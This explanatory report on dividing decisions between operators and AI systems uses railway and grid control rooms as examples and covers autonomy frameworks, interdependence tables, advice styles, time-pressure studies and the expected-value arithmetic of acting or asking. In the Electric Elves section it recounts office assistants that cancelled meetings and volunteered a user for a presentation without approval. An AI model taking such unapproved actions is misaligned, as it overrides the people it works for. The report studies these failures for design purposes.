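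"Operator" here means the most hands-on user. A dispatcher who only approves an AI's choices is an "approver" on this scale, though they are still the operator in the wider sense of the person responsible for the outcome.

Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver role for work with many low-stakes decisions. They accept the observer role mainly in closed environments, or where a person's intervention would make the result worse. They argue for these matches without testing them, but their central point is sound. Autonomy is a design choice and does not follow automatically from capability, because a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step.

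Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, divide an agent's autonomy into four kinds of authority: carrying out a task, breaking it into smaller tasks, starting new tasks, and changing who works with whom. The same agent can be given different authority in a prototype and in a regulated product. This is a practical checklist for anyone setting up a coding agent. However, Hasan and colleagues combine the four kinds into five levels, from a passive tool to an "autonomous orchestrator", which leaves out some sensible combinations. For example, there is no separate level for an agent that may break up its task but not start new ones.

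Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford measured what workers want in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). Their Human Agency Scale runs in the opposite direction to most others, with more human involvement at the top:

- H1: the AI handles the task alone.
- H2: it needs a little human input at a few key points.
- H3: the person and the AI work as equal partners.
- H4: the AI needs substantial human input to complete the task.
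- H5: the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US workers about tasks in their own jobs and asked AI experts to rate the same tasks. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and workers often wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The survey can help predict where staff will resist a new division of work. It cannot show which division produces better decisions, and the experts based their ratings on the AI of early 2025.

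### One delayed train in three frameworks

Suppose an intercity train is running twelve minutes late and will reach a busy junction in eight minutes. Routing software predicts a conflict with a regional train, compares the possible routes and selects one that skips a station. It announces its choice and sets the route 90 seconds later unless the dispatcher objects.

| Framework | Description of the arrangement | What it reveals | What it hides |
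|---|---|---|---|
| Four functions, with the ten levels | High automation in acquiring and analysing information, level 6 in selecting the route, high automation in setting it | The dispatcher has to judge a choice using information that the software gathered | Who tells the driver and the passengers |
| EASA's levels | 2A if the dispatcher can check every choice, 2B if the software decides some by itself | Whether the dispatcher's authority is full or partial | The difference between the software's reliable forecasts and its more doubtful route choices |
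| Feng and colleagues' user roles | Between approver and observer, because the dispatcher can stop a route but silence lets it proceed | The dispatcher cannot edit the route or ask for another | Other people affected, such as the dispatcher of the next area |

The user roles show a fault that the other two descriptions do not. The dispatcher can block a route but has no way to ask for one that keeps a particular stop. Suppose the dispatcher has just heard that a school group is waiting at the station the train would skip. They have to work out a route that keeps the stop by hand while the train gets closer to the junction.

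None of the three descriptions covers whether 90 seconds is long enough. Answering that requires a time budget. They also leave out the phone call about the school group. The software needs that information to choose well, and only the dispatcher has it.

### The dispute over levels

Critics consider omissions like these a basic flaw in autonomy levels. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reviewed the department's studies of the levels in a 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, and found them of little help to designers. It objected that levels focus attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator, and that they suggest a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission. The board wanted designers to state which mental tasks the person does and which the computer does, and to let this division vary with the phase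 of the mission and the person's rank.

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues argued against treating autonomy as a single quantity. They distinguished *self-sufficiency*, the ability to do something without help, from *self-directedness*, the freedom to do it without outside control. For example, routing software may be able to cancel a train but lack permission to do so. It may also have permission to reroute trains in a snowstorm that it cannot handle. The second case is much more dangerous, and a single score for autonomy could hide the difference.

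Sidney Dekker and David Woods had made a related objection in 2002, arguing that levels of automation encourage designers to treat people and machines as interchangeable, as if a task could move from one to the other without changing the remaining work. The Maastricht trial supports their argument. When the automation took over some flights, the controllers had the new task of steering their own flights around them.

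David Kaber and Mica Endsley each published a defence of levels in 2018. The National Academies summarise it in four points:

- Levels give "semi-autonomous" a precise meaning by showing how people and machines can share control of a function.
- They let researchers predict how automation will affect workload, situation awareness and performance.
- A system's level can change over time.
- Anyone who builds automation has to decide how much of each function to automate, whatever they call that decision.

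The National Academies' committee sided with Kaber and Endsley, though Endsley chaired it. Their strongest point is about prediction, because the experiments on automation failures found regular effects that designers can use. Their point about change over time is an answer to the Defense Science Board only where designers vary the level, and EASA's levels stay fixed by design.

The defence is weaker on interdependence. A designer who knows that software selects routes at level 6 knows to worry about the dispatcher's situation awareness, but not that the dispatcher needs a way to tell the software about a school group. The committee itself called for more research on how people and AI can share a function, and it found few methods for analysing their interactions in detail. Levels remain useful for a first comparison of designs, but the designer then needs another method to work out what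 each partner must provide the other.

*Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*, by Pham, Ali and colleagues, proposes dropping fixed roles in air traffic control. Whichever partner is more capable at a given moment should be in control, but the human controller should keep the final say. These rules conflict whenever the AI is more capable and the controller disagrees with it, so a workable design has to state in advance which rule prevails.

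### Interdependence analysis

Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues developed a method called *coactive design*, which they set out in full in 2014. It starts from what the partners need from each other and treats the AI's autonomy as secondary. Its main tool is an interdependence analysis table, which a designer fills in as follows:

1. Break the task into subtasks and list what each requires, such as a piece of information, a skill or access to a control.
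2. Choose who might perform each subtask and who might support them. Include more than one arrangement.
3. Rate the performer. Johnson and colleagues use four colours, meaning that the performer can do everything, can do it but not fully reliably, can contribute but needs help, or cannot do it.
4. Rate the supporter. Their help may make the work more efficient, make it more reliable or be essential, or they may be unable to help.
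5. Look for dependencies. Some are unavoidable, because the performer cannot finish without help. Others are optional, and designers tend to overlook these.
6. For each dependency worth supporting, specify what the partners must be able to observe about each other, what they must be able to predict, and how one can direct the other.

The designer then builds the interface and repeats the analysis, because a new feature can create new dependencies. For the late train, part of the table might look like this:

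| Subtask | AI as performer | Dispatcher as supporter | What the interface needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict when the train will reach the junction | Can do it, but not fully reliably | Improves reliability: the driver has reported a faulty door | A list of the reports behind the forecast, and a way to add one |
| Find the routes that are free | Can do it alone | Adds little | Nothing beyond a display of the routes |
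| Decide whether the train may skip a station | Needs help | Essential: knows about the school group | A warning that the route skips a stop, and a way to require the stop |
| Set the route | Can do it alone | Improves reliability by catching a mistake | Notice before the route changes, and a way to cancel |
| Warn the driver by radio | Cannot do it | Essential: must make the call | A prompt to call, with the new route on screen |

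The original software's only control was an objection button, but the table shows that the dispatcher needs a way to add a report, a way to require a stop, and time for a radio call. A designer should also add a column for time to the table, because a dispatcher who has to do all this within 90 seconds cannot provide the help the design relies on.

The evidence for the method is encouraging but limited. A team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition used it to design the operator's interface for a simulated disaster-response robot, and won the US government's Virtual Robotics Challenge in 2013. It is unclear how much the method contributed, because the team also had excellent robotics engineers and no comparable team used the same robot software without the analysis. The ratings are also the designer's judgements. Operators should check them because they know about work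 the designer may miss, such as the phone calls.

### Team design patterns

An interdependence table for a whole control room quickly becomes long. *Team design patterns* are reusable descriptions of how people and AI systems divide a recurring kind of work. Jurriaan van Diggelen and Johnson published a simple picture language for them in 2019, in which human and machine figures lift blocks that stand for work. To use the approach, a designer can:

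1. Describe the situation and the work it involves.
2. Draw who does the *direct work*, which moves the task forward, and who does the *indirect work*, such as supervising or briefing a partner.
3. List what the pattern requires, along with its advantages and disadvantages.
4. Link it to other patterns and state what triggers the change from one to another.
5. Try the patterns with the people who will use them.

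In a railway control room, one pattern might have the AI propose routes while the dispatcher decides. If a line closes and thirty trains need new routes, the team could switch to a pattern in which the AI handles freight trains and the dispatcher passenger trains. The drawing shows that someone has to do the indirect work of explaining the situation at the switch, which describing the change as "level 4" to "level 7" would not show. A team design pattern describes the working relationship in which people and AI carry out coordinated actions such as clearing a blocked line, while a play, which also prepares people in advance, prescribes one of those actions.

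Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tested three patterns in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (2021). Healthcare professionals worked with an AI agent on a simulated triage task, deciding what care each patient should receive when there were too few resources for everyone. They worked under time pressure and could not always follow every medical guideline, so some decisions were moral choices. The patterns gave the agent increasing autonomy:

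- In *decision support*, the agent advised and the professional decided about every patient.
- In *dynamic task allocation*, the agent divided the patients, handling some itself and leaving morally sensitive cases to the professional.
- In *supervised autonomy*, the professional stated their values beforehand. The agent then made decisions in line with those values while the professional watched and could intervene.

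The participants found the simulation believable. They felt in control of whether the team acted morally when they quickly saw the consequences of their choices, but felt less in control and less responsible when the consequences appeared much later. They made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, though they later described them as useful. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that time pressure or too much trust in the agent may explain this.

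The study was exploratory and relied heavily on self-reports, so its results can't be used to rank the three patterns by decision quality. Participants' sense of control may also differ from the control they actually had. The result about delay still matters to designers, because when decisions are too fast for people, setting an AI's values or limits in advance is often the only way to control it. For example, someone who sets a protective relay's limits may feel little responsibility for what it disconnects months later.

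### A rule for choosing

The frameworks describe possible ways to divide work but offer little guidance on which to choose. A workable rule is to consider the time available first, then whether the human or the AI is more accurate and whether the decision can be reversed, and finally to check who is accountable.

| Situation | AI's role | Operator's role |
|---|---|---|
| The operator needs more time than the decision allows | Notices, decides and acts within preset limits | Sets the limits beforehand and reviews the results |
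| There is enough time, and the operator decides more accurately | Notices and analyses | Decides, then acts or tells the AI to act |
| There is enough time, the AI decides more accurately, and the action is easy to reverse | Decides and acts | Monitors and reverses mistakes |
| There is enough time, the AI decides more accurately, and the action is hard to reverse | Proposes, and acts after approval | Contributes information the AI lacks, then approves or rejects |

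The designer should apply the rule to each decision separately. For the late train, the AI should find free routes, and the dispatcher should decide whether to skip a station, because the dispatcher knows who is waiting there and has time to decide. If thirty trains need new routes at once, the dispatcher no longer has time to consider each one. The AI can then act alone within limits the dispatcher has set, such as never skipping the last train of the day.

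**Time available** is the criterion with the firmest basis, because a time budget shows whether the operator can take part at all. The National Academies accept that AI may have to act by itself when time is short, as in cybersecurity. They also cite a US Air Force system that takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. The system has saved several lives, although it may make pilots complacent. Even when time is short, if the AI's action would on average do more harm than no action, the designer has to find more time or leave the function manual.

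Experiments support assigning work by **relative accuracy**. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was more accurate and to hurt when the AI was. A designer should therefore measure the operator, the AI and the pair on the same cases before adding a human check. The check is worthwhile if the operator can recognise the AI's mistakes or has information the AI lacks. These averages come mostly from experiments in which both partners saw much the same information, so they apply less to a dispatcher who can learn more by telephone.

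The case for considering **reversibility** when assigning roles rests mainly on reasoning. It makes sense to require more checking before an action that nobody can undo, and Feng and colleagues similarly reserve the approver role for decisions where mistakes do little harm. But an approval step prevents harm only if the person examines what they approve, and they warn that disengaged users may approve the agent's requests without examining them.

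**Accountability** is a legal and ethical requirement, so designers cannot use accuracy data to assign it. EASA holds that accountability at Levels 1 and 2 stays as it is today, but expects the transfer of authority at Level 3 to need special consideration. The designer should name the person who will answer for each decision and check that they have the information, time and power to influence it. If the dispatcher answers for a skipped station but can only watch the software skip it, the designer should give the dispatcher that decision or make someone else answerable, such as the manager who set the software's limits.

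## Choosing how the AI takes part in a decision

Settling the roles leaves open how the AI carries out its part. Suppose routing software may only advise on the late intercity train, and the dispatcher decides which train enters the junction first. The software could advise in at least six styles:

- **One recommendation.** It proposes sending the intercity train through first and gives a reason.
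- **Several options with trade-offs.** It lists three routes, with the delay to each train and the stops each route would miss.
- **Evidence for and against each option.** It shows what favours each route and what counts against it, but recommends none.
- **A critique of the operator's own plan.** The dispatcher enters a plan to hold the regional train, and the software warns that its passengers would miss a connection.
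- **Questions.** It asks whether anyone is waiting at the station that the fastest route would skip.
- **Silence until asked.** It calculates routes but displays nothing until the dispatcher requests them.

The dispatcher has the same authority in all six styles. The styles differ in how much thinking the dispatcher does before deciding, and in which mistakes are easy to make. A question could prompt the dispatcher to mention the school group, which isn't in the software's data, while a single recommendation gives the dispatcher no reason to mention it. Designers can also combine styles, for example by hiding the evidence until the dispatcher asks for it.

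### Recommendations or evidence

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025) describes how explainable AI has traditionally recommended an answer and then justified it. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed an alternative called *evaluative AI* in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023). The software may filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it does not have to recommend any. The operator picks an option and asks for the evidence for and against it, perhaps compared with another option. Miller wanted people to rely on evidence instead of recommendations and to keep control over which options they explore.

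Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this on 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them. They calculated the evidence from how much more common a feature is under one option than under the others:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | option) ÷ P(feature | other options)]

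A positive weight supports the option and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 60% of high-priced houses have a fireplace but only 20% of the others do. A fireplace then has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. The software can add up the weights of all the features, but its model treats the features as independent, so it may count the same evidence twice when two features reflect the same fact.

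| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right | Average time for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's prediction and the evidence about it | 74% | 18% | 17.9 minutes |
| The same evidence without the prediction | 54% | 41% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence about all three prices, without a prediction | 53% | 24% | 18.1 minutes |

Compared with a plain recommendation, showing people evidence about all three prices cut their agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points but raised their disagreement with right ones by about 7. People shown the evidence also scored slightly better on a measure that rewards being confident only when right. If people kept relying on the AI at these rates, a plain recommendation would lead to more correct decisions once the AI was right more than about 76% of the time. Testing with an AI that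 is wrong half the time therefore makes evidence look better than it would with a more accurate AI.

Evidence can also mislead people. The researchers asked another 95 people to explain their choices. For one house, the evidence pointed to a medium price when the true price was high, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium.

A second test found no benefit. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each individual, such as age and education. The AI was right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool. Some participants had no AI. The others received a recommendation, the evidence for and against, both, or two buttons that revealed the evidence.

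Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, although the people with buttons had the worst average score. People with access to evidence took 52 to 57 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 seconds for those with only a recommendation or no AI. About 63% of those with buttons opened the evidence every time. Participants with any form of AI mentioned fewer facts when they explained their decisions than those without AI, which suggests that they left some of the thinking to the software even when it made no recommendation.

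The two experiments differ in the task and the quality of the AI, among other things, so they do not establish why one succeeded and the other failed. It may have mattered that Le and colleagues displayed the evidence from the start, while the other experiment hid it. Both gave members of the public unfamiliar problems, whereas Miller had in mind infrequent decisions with more at stake. A grid engineer might make better use of evidence about a line they know well. For now, evaluative AI is a reasonable choice where the AI is often wrong and the operator can judge the evidence, but the experiments do not justify using it everywhere. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for extending the approach to several AI models that argue over the options.

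### Four kinds of support

A good style should also leave the operator better at the job. The AI4REALNET framework, as Leyli-abadi and colleagues present it, lists four ways an AI's interface can support human thinking and learning. The examples here come from a grid control room:

- *Transparency* helps the operator interpret the AI's output. The display might show which wind forecast led the AI to expect an overload.
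- *Exploration* lets the operator investigate the problem. A dispatcher could enter their own switching plan and compare it with the AI's.
- *Animation* prompts the operator to reflect or contribute. The AI might ask whether a proposed action fits what the dispatcher knows about the substation, or issue an alert when it proposes an action it has never proposed before.
- *Mirroring* shows people patterns in their own decisions. A dispatcher might learn that they avoid switching at one substation even when it would be the safest remedy.

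Transparency has been studied the most. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023), a review of 48 articles, found that developers need to know how a model works internally, while users need information about its results and behaviour. Telling users about the model's limitations and possible failures can increase their trust, but designers should still check whether it helps users reject bad advice.

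The other three kinds are mostly proposals. GridOptions, the planning tool that already uses evaluative AI, offers operators several plans but does not directly support learning or motivation. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest adding plan comparison, questions, alerts and mirroring, but have not tested whether these improve decisions. Exploration and animation take the operator's time during the decision, while mirroring can wait until the end of a shift. But operators may resent mirroring if managers use the same data to rate their performance.

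### Advice under time pressure

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It also gave a short reason that participants could check.

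Some participants saw the recommendation immediately, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. Participants under time pressure had a 60-second countdown for each puzzle, plus 20 seconds to reconsider if they had to answer first, and could still answer after the countdown ended. In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without the countdown. Over-reliance in the table is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people followed.

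| AI advice | Accuracy without → with countdown | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | Not applicable |
| Before the person answers | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| After the person answers | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

People without an AI became much less accurate when they had to hurry. Among those who saw the AI's recommendation immediately, accuracy fell by only three points because the AI was usually right, but they followed far more bad advice. A manager who tracked only average accuracy would have missed this increase in over-reliance. Making people answer before they saw the recommendation kept over-reliance lower under time pressure and added 14 seconds to each puzzle.

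An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, found no clear rise in over-reliance. These participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the countdown, and once they had worked with it, they stayed fast without it. Operators might similarly keep deciding quickly after a busy hour, even when they have more time to think.

People who followed the most bad advice in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too, but personality questionnaires did not reliably identify them beforehand. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, answering before seeing the advice raised these people's accuracy from 55% to 70%. Everyone else was just as accurate, and faster, when the advice came immediately. This suggests that an AI could adapt its style to the person, but changing styles can also increase over-reliance. Without time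 pressure, a further group that received a random mixture of styles over-relied on immediate recommendations more than people who always received them.

Time pressure can also make people ignore advice. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gómez Caballero and Huang (2023) studied people who answered before they saw the AI's advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues, giving people less time to study the problem did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI, and giving them less time to revise their answer usually reduced it. Swaroop and colleagues also cite Rastogi and colleagues, who found that people with more time moved further from the AI's recommendation and closer to their own knowledge.

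These results are broadly consistent with *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters. Hurried people tend to keep the AI's answer if they see it first, but if they must answer first, they may keep their own answer even when the AI has found a mistake in it. A designer who makes operators answer first therefore also has to give them time to change their minds. The alien puzzles showed all the relevant facts on one screen and mistakes had no harmful consequences, so these effects may differ considerably in size in a control room.

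### The styles people adopt

Users also choose their own collaboration styles, whatever the designer intended. Two names for effective users became popular after Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with Boston Consulting Group management consultants. NAB Amplify reported that *centaurs* divide tasks between themselves and the AI, while *cyborgs* work in tandem with it.

Steven Randazzo, Dell'Acqua and colleagues later looked more closely at how consultants used an AI on a business strategy task. Their article in Fortune (2026) describes nearly 5,000 interactions between 244 consultants and GPT-4. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, summarises the patterns they found, including the less flattering *self-automator*.

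| Pattern | Share of consultants | How they worked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborg | 60% | Used the AI at every stage, broke the task into steps, checked its output and argued with it | Gained new skills in using AI, but it could still confidently reinforce a wrong approach |
| Centaur | 14% | Decided what to do and how, and used the AI for background, methods and polishing | Made the most accurate recommendations and strengthened their own expertise |
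| Self-automator | 27% | Put all the data into one or two prompts and accepted the result | Worked fast and produced polished but shallow answers, and gained neither kind of skill |

One centaur asked the AI for the formula for a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in a spreadsheet. Among the self-automators, 44% did not change a word of the AI's output.

The institute advises managers to encourage centaurs where errors would do serious harm, and cyborgs where the work calls for ideas or persuasion. This is plausible, but the consultants chose their own patterns, so centaurs may have been more accurate because they were already better at the task. There were also only about 34 of them. GPT-4 is an old model now, and a better one will fail less often when given a whole task, though a user who never checks the result will not notice the failures.

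MIT Sloan reports that Katherine Kellogg, who co-wrote the study, suggests interfaces that display the AI's uncertainty or require users to answer a few standard questions before they start. The questions are a form of animation for office work. They may slow self-automators down, but people who paste everything into one prompt may also paste in their answers.

Anthropic (2026), which makes the widely used assistant Claude, has measured how common these habits are outside experiments. It sorts conversations into types such as *directive*, in which the user hands over a task with little discussion, and *task iteration*, in which the user and the AI refine the work together. PPC Land reports that collaborative types made up 53% of conversations on Claude's own website and apps in February 2026, up from 52% the previous November. Automated use dominated when companies connected Claude to their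 own software, according to Anthropic's January report, but its share fell sharply in the February data.

How people work with AI depends heavily on the task. Slator's *New Anthropic Economic Index Translation Data 2026* (2026) found that people mostly give Claude translation work as a single instruction. None of these figures measure whether users check what they receive. A user who asks five times for a more cheerful tone counts as collaborative, even if they never read the text's argument.

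### Initiative, disagreement and personality

An AI that speaks without being asked can catch something the operator has missed, but it can also interrupt. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied agents that could speak unasked. They randomly assigned 2,234 people in the United States to work either with another person or with an agent built on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to create advertisements for a think tank's annual report in a shared workspace. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the agent to choose whether to send a message, edit the text, change the image or wait. Only people could submit the finished advertisements.

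People who worked with an agent each submitted 50% more advertisements than people who worked with another person. Independent raters preferred the text of these advertisements but liked the images less, and the advertisements were more alike. When the researchers ran 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, both kinds of team's advertisements performed about equally well. The 50% increase is in output per person. Each pair of people submitted about 7.6 advertisements, while each person with an agent submitted about 5.8, so the agent did not fully replace a second worker.

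Working with an agent led people to send 56% more messages and make 73% fewer edits to the text themselves. In teams with an agent, people who kept their messages to the task tended to produce better advertisements. Friendly conversation was associated with worse advertisements in these teams, but with higher output in human pairs. These links are only correlations. The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of initiative, because every agent could act without waiting for a request and nobody worked alone.

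Ju and Aral also varied the agents' personalities. A line in each agent's instructions set it high or low on each of five standard traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. The results for the 1,258 people with agents appear in Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*. The three largest effects were all harmful:

- Extraverted people with a conscientious agent produced advertisements that were 0.39 standard deviations worse.
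- Conscientious people with an agreeable agent did 0.29 standard deviations worse.
- Neurotic people with a conscientious agent did 0.26 standard deviations worse.

In all three pairings, the agent questioned its partner slightly less and took direction slightly more than an agent with the opposite setting. Ju and Aral suggest that this compliance may have lowered quality, but they measured disagreement from the chat records and did not assign it at random, so this is still a hypothesis. Participants' own ratings of the teamwork showed no reliable effect from any pairing, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

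Results from an advertising task do not yet justify matching a control room's AI to its operators' personalities. The finding about compliance is more useful because a designer can check for it directly. If a dispatcher enters a plan with a known flaw, an AI meant to critique plans should object, whatever tone it uses and however confident the dispatcher sounds.

### Fitting the style to the time available

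Experiments give rough timings for only some of the styles. Kornowicz's participants took 10 to 16 seconds longer with evidence than with a bare recommendation, and Swaroop's participants took 14 seconds longer when they answered first. Control-room problems are more complicated, so designers should measure these delays with their own operators. The other entries in the table are based mainly on reasoning about what each style requires of a person.

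| Style | Time it needs | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Enough to check one proposal | The operator accepts bad advice | Agreement stays high when the advice is wrong |
| Several options | Enough to compare them, and more for each one added | The operator takes the first on the list, or the best option is missing | Choices change when the order changes, or operators often write their own plan |
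| Evidence for and against | Enough to read and weigh both sides | The evidence misleads, or nobody reads it | Different operators make the same mistake, or leave the evidence unopened |
| Critique of a plan | Enough to make a plan, read the critique and revise | The operator defends the plan, or the AI approves everything | Plans survive valid objections, or bad plans receive none |
| Questions | Enough to think before answering | Answering becomes a routine | Answers are identical and arrive within a second or two |
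| Silence until asked | None until the operator asks | The operator does not realise they need help | Few requests come before decisions that go wrong |

A high acceptance rate does not necessarily mean success. Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a dispatcher accepts its advice in 95. At least five of the accepted recommendations were wrong, but the overall rate does not separate them from the correct ones. The control room therefore has to record acceptance separately for right and wrong advice, which it can do only once it knows how each case turned out.

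The dispatcher with the overloaded line had about four minutes to spare, which is too little for an open-ended discussion but enough for one recommendation and the most serious objection to it. If another alarm uses up that time, the dispatcher still has a complete proposal to accept or reject, which would be more useful than a half-read list of evidence. Tomorrow's line shutdown leaves about seven hours to spare, so the dispatcher can write a plan first, have the AI criticise it, and then telephone the repair crew about anything the critique brings up.

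## Calculating when the AI should act, ask or wait

An AI that has permission to act can instead ask the operator or do nothing. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, gives a way to compare the average gain or loss from each option.

Eric Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied this idea to LookOut, an experimental assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely they were to want to schedule something. It could then draft an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

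Horvitz gave each outcome a value between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability that the user wants help, then:

expected value of acting = *p* × value of wanted help + (1 − *p*) × value of unwanted help

The expected values of asking and of doing nothing follow the same pattern, and the best choice is whichever is highest. These values are illustrative:

| LookOut's choice | User wants an appointment | User does not |
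|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing when *p* is below 33%, ask when it is between 33% and 78%, and act when it is higher. Asking is never the best choice in hindsight, but it avoids the worst outcomes, so it is the best option when the assistant is unsure. But if questions annoyed the user enough to lower both values for asking by 0.2, LookOut should never ask.

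The thresholds change with the situation. Unwanted help does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should require a higher probability that the user wants help before it acts. A rushed user loses more when help fails to appear, which lowers the threshold. Horvitz also designed LookOut to do less when it had less information. If it could not work out the date of a meeting, it opened the most relevant week of the calendar and left the rest to the user.

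### How much delay a question is worth

The same arithmetic applies when the goal is clear but the AI may choose badly. Suppose routing software has to decide which train enters a junction first, and can either set the route or ask the dispatcher. The figures are again illustrative, with costs in minutes of delay added up over all trains:

- The software chooses wrongly 10% of the time.
- The dispatcher chooses wrongly 3% of the time.
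- A wrong choice costs 100.

Acting now loses 10 on average. Asking loses 3, plus whatever the delay costs while everyone waits for an answer. The software should therefore ask if:

(AI's error rate − operator's error rate) × cost of an error > cost of the delay

The left side is 7. If one train is waiting at the junction, each minute of delay adds 1 to the right side, so asking is better as long as the answer comes within 7 minutes. If ten trains are waiting, each minute adds 10 and the limit falls to 42 seconds. A fixed rule such as "ask whenever confidence is below 95%" would treat both cases the same way, although the software should probably ask when one train is waiting and act when ten are.

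Asking also interrupts the dispatcher. If answering takes the dispatcher's attention from another train and causes an average loss of 2, asking is worthwhile only if the loss from the delay is less than 5.

### When nobody answers

The dispatcher may be on the telephone and not answer the AI's question. Horvitz's equations have no term for a late reply. LookOut withdrew an unanswered question after a while, which did little harm because the user could still make the appointment by hand.

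Silence did much more harm in the Electric Elves, a set of office assistants described in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011). A research group at the University of Southern California used them in 2000. Each user had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user to give a presentation and order lunch. Its hardest job was deciding what to tell colleagues when its user might be late for a meeting.

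The first version learned from users' past choices when to ask and what to do. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted by itself. This led to new failures:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from earlier examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its user did not reply in time.
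- A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, after another unanswered question.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an assistant should plan a whole sequence of steps, which they called a *transfer-of-control strategy*, before it hands over a decision. In their notation, H(5)A means the human has five minutes to decide and then the AI acts. D stands for a change of plan that allows more time, such as postponing a meeting. HDHA means the AI asks the human, postpones, asks again, and then acts.

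To compare strategies, the researchers estimated how good each party's decision would be, how likely the user was to reply at each moment, how much harm waiting would do, and the harm and benefit of postponing the meeting. They then rebuilt Friday around a *Markov decision process*, a method that considers possible future events to find the plan with the best average result. A wrong cancellation now carried a large penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling. Where its own judgement was poor, it could postpone the meeting to give the user longer to reply. Each postponement carried a larger penalty than the last, and only three were allowed, so Friday chose one long postponement over many short ones.

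The calculated values show why no single strategy was enough:

| Strategy | Small meeting, user in the office | Large meeting, user away from the department |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Ask, then act if there is no reply | 41.9 | 14.6 |
| Ask, postpone, then act | 42.05 | 7.7 |

Asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277 in the first case and far worse in the second. Asking was clearly worthwhile for the small meeting but gained nothing for the large one, because the absent user was unlikely to answer in time and postponing would have disturbed many people.

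Ten people used the assistants heavily for about seven months, and the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. None of the earlier disasters happened again after the change to the new method. This is encouraging, but the users belonged to the group that built the system, and the researchers did not run the old and new versions side by side. Some users also began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

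### Deriving a deadline

The AI should keep waiting for an answer only as long as the likely benefit of waiting another minute outweighs the harm caused by the delay.

Suppose the dispatcher takes 5 minutes to reply on average, and the chance of a reply in the next moment is the same however long the software has already waited. A reply lowers the expected loss from 10 to 3, a gain of 7. Waiting therefore gains an average of 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 per minute.

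Now suppose the junction is empty at first, and one more train joins the queue every five minutes. Treating the queue as growing smoothly, delay costs 0.2*t* per minute at minute *t*. The software should stop waiting when the cost catches up with the gain:

0.2*t* = 1.4, so *t* = 7 minutes

There is a 75% chance that the dispatcher replies before then. The average losses under four plans are:

| Plan | Loss from errors | Loss from delay | Total |
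|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Ask, and act after 5 minutes | 5.58 | 1.32 | 6.90 |
| Ask, and act after 7 minutes | 4.73 | 2.04 | 6.77 |
| Ask, and wait as long as it takes | 3.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 |

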